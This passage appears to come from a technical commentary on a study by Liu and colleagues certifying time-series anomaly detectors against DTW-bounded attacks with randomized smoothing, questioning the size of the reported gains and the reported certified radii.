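Liu and colleagues report their largest gain over a norm-certified detector on UCR-1, a univariate dataset. In attacks with a DTW budget of 1, their detector had an F1 score of 0.948 and the norm-certified detector had 0.761, a gain of 18.7 percentage points. The gain on data from a Mars rover was 11.2 points.

The median score and a denoising step are likely causes of these gains. The radius formula can't be, because it certifies decisions after the detector has made them. On UCR-1, smoothing raised the F1 score from 0.672 to 0.949 even without an attack. Liu and colleagues don't report how the norm-certified detector performed without an attack, so some of the 18.7 points may reflect a better detector.

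The sample size also limits these certificates. With 1,000 copies, a noise level of 0.5 and the stated confidence of 99.9%, r can't exceed about 1.23, and the DTW radius can't exceed r. Yet for one detector, the largest reported radii on three datasets are between 2.2 and 2.4, which would require millions of copies.

### Why rapidly varying signals get no guarantee

When a signal changes quickly, nearby values differ greatly, so the slacks are large and R soon exceeds r. In the main experiments, windows had 50 steps and DTW could match values up to four steps apart. If every value differs by 0.2 from some value within four steps, R is 0.2 × √50 ≈ 1.41. The largest possible r is 1.23, so the window gets no certificate even if all 1,000 noisy copies lead to the same decision.

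Longer windows and more flexible matching both increase R. On server data, Liu and colleagues certified 93% of 10-step windows but only 41% of 200-step windows. For 50-step windows, the certified share fell from 83% to 71% when they let DTW match values up to ten steps apart instead of two.

The zero radius is partly due to a weakness in the proof, which treats each step's slack separately even though an attacker would need one consistent alignment to use all of it. But DTW itself causes some of the difficulty, since any positive radius must also cover the shifts to which DTW assigns zero distance.

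Liu and colleagues leave classification to future work, and ECGs would be a difficult place to start. If a Gaussian-smoothed classifier gives all 10,000 noisy copies of a signal the same label, its certified Euclidean radius is about 3.4 times the standard deviation of the noise. The flat test signal needs a radius of 3.46 for any DTW certificate, so the noise would need a standard deviation of about 1, half the height of the peak.
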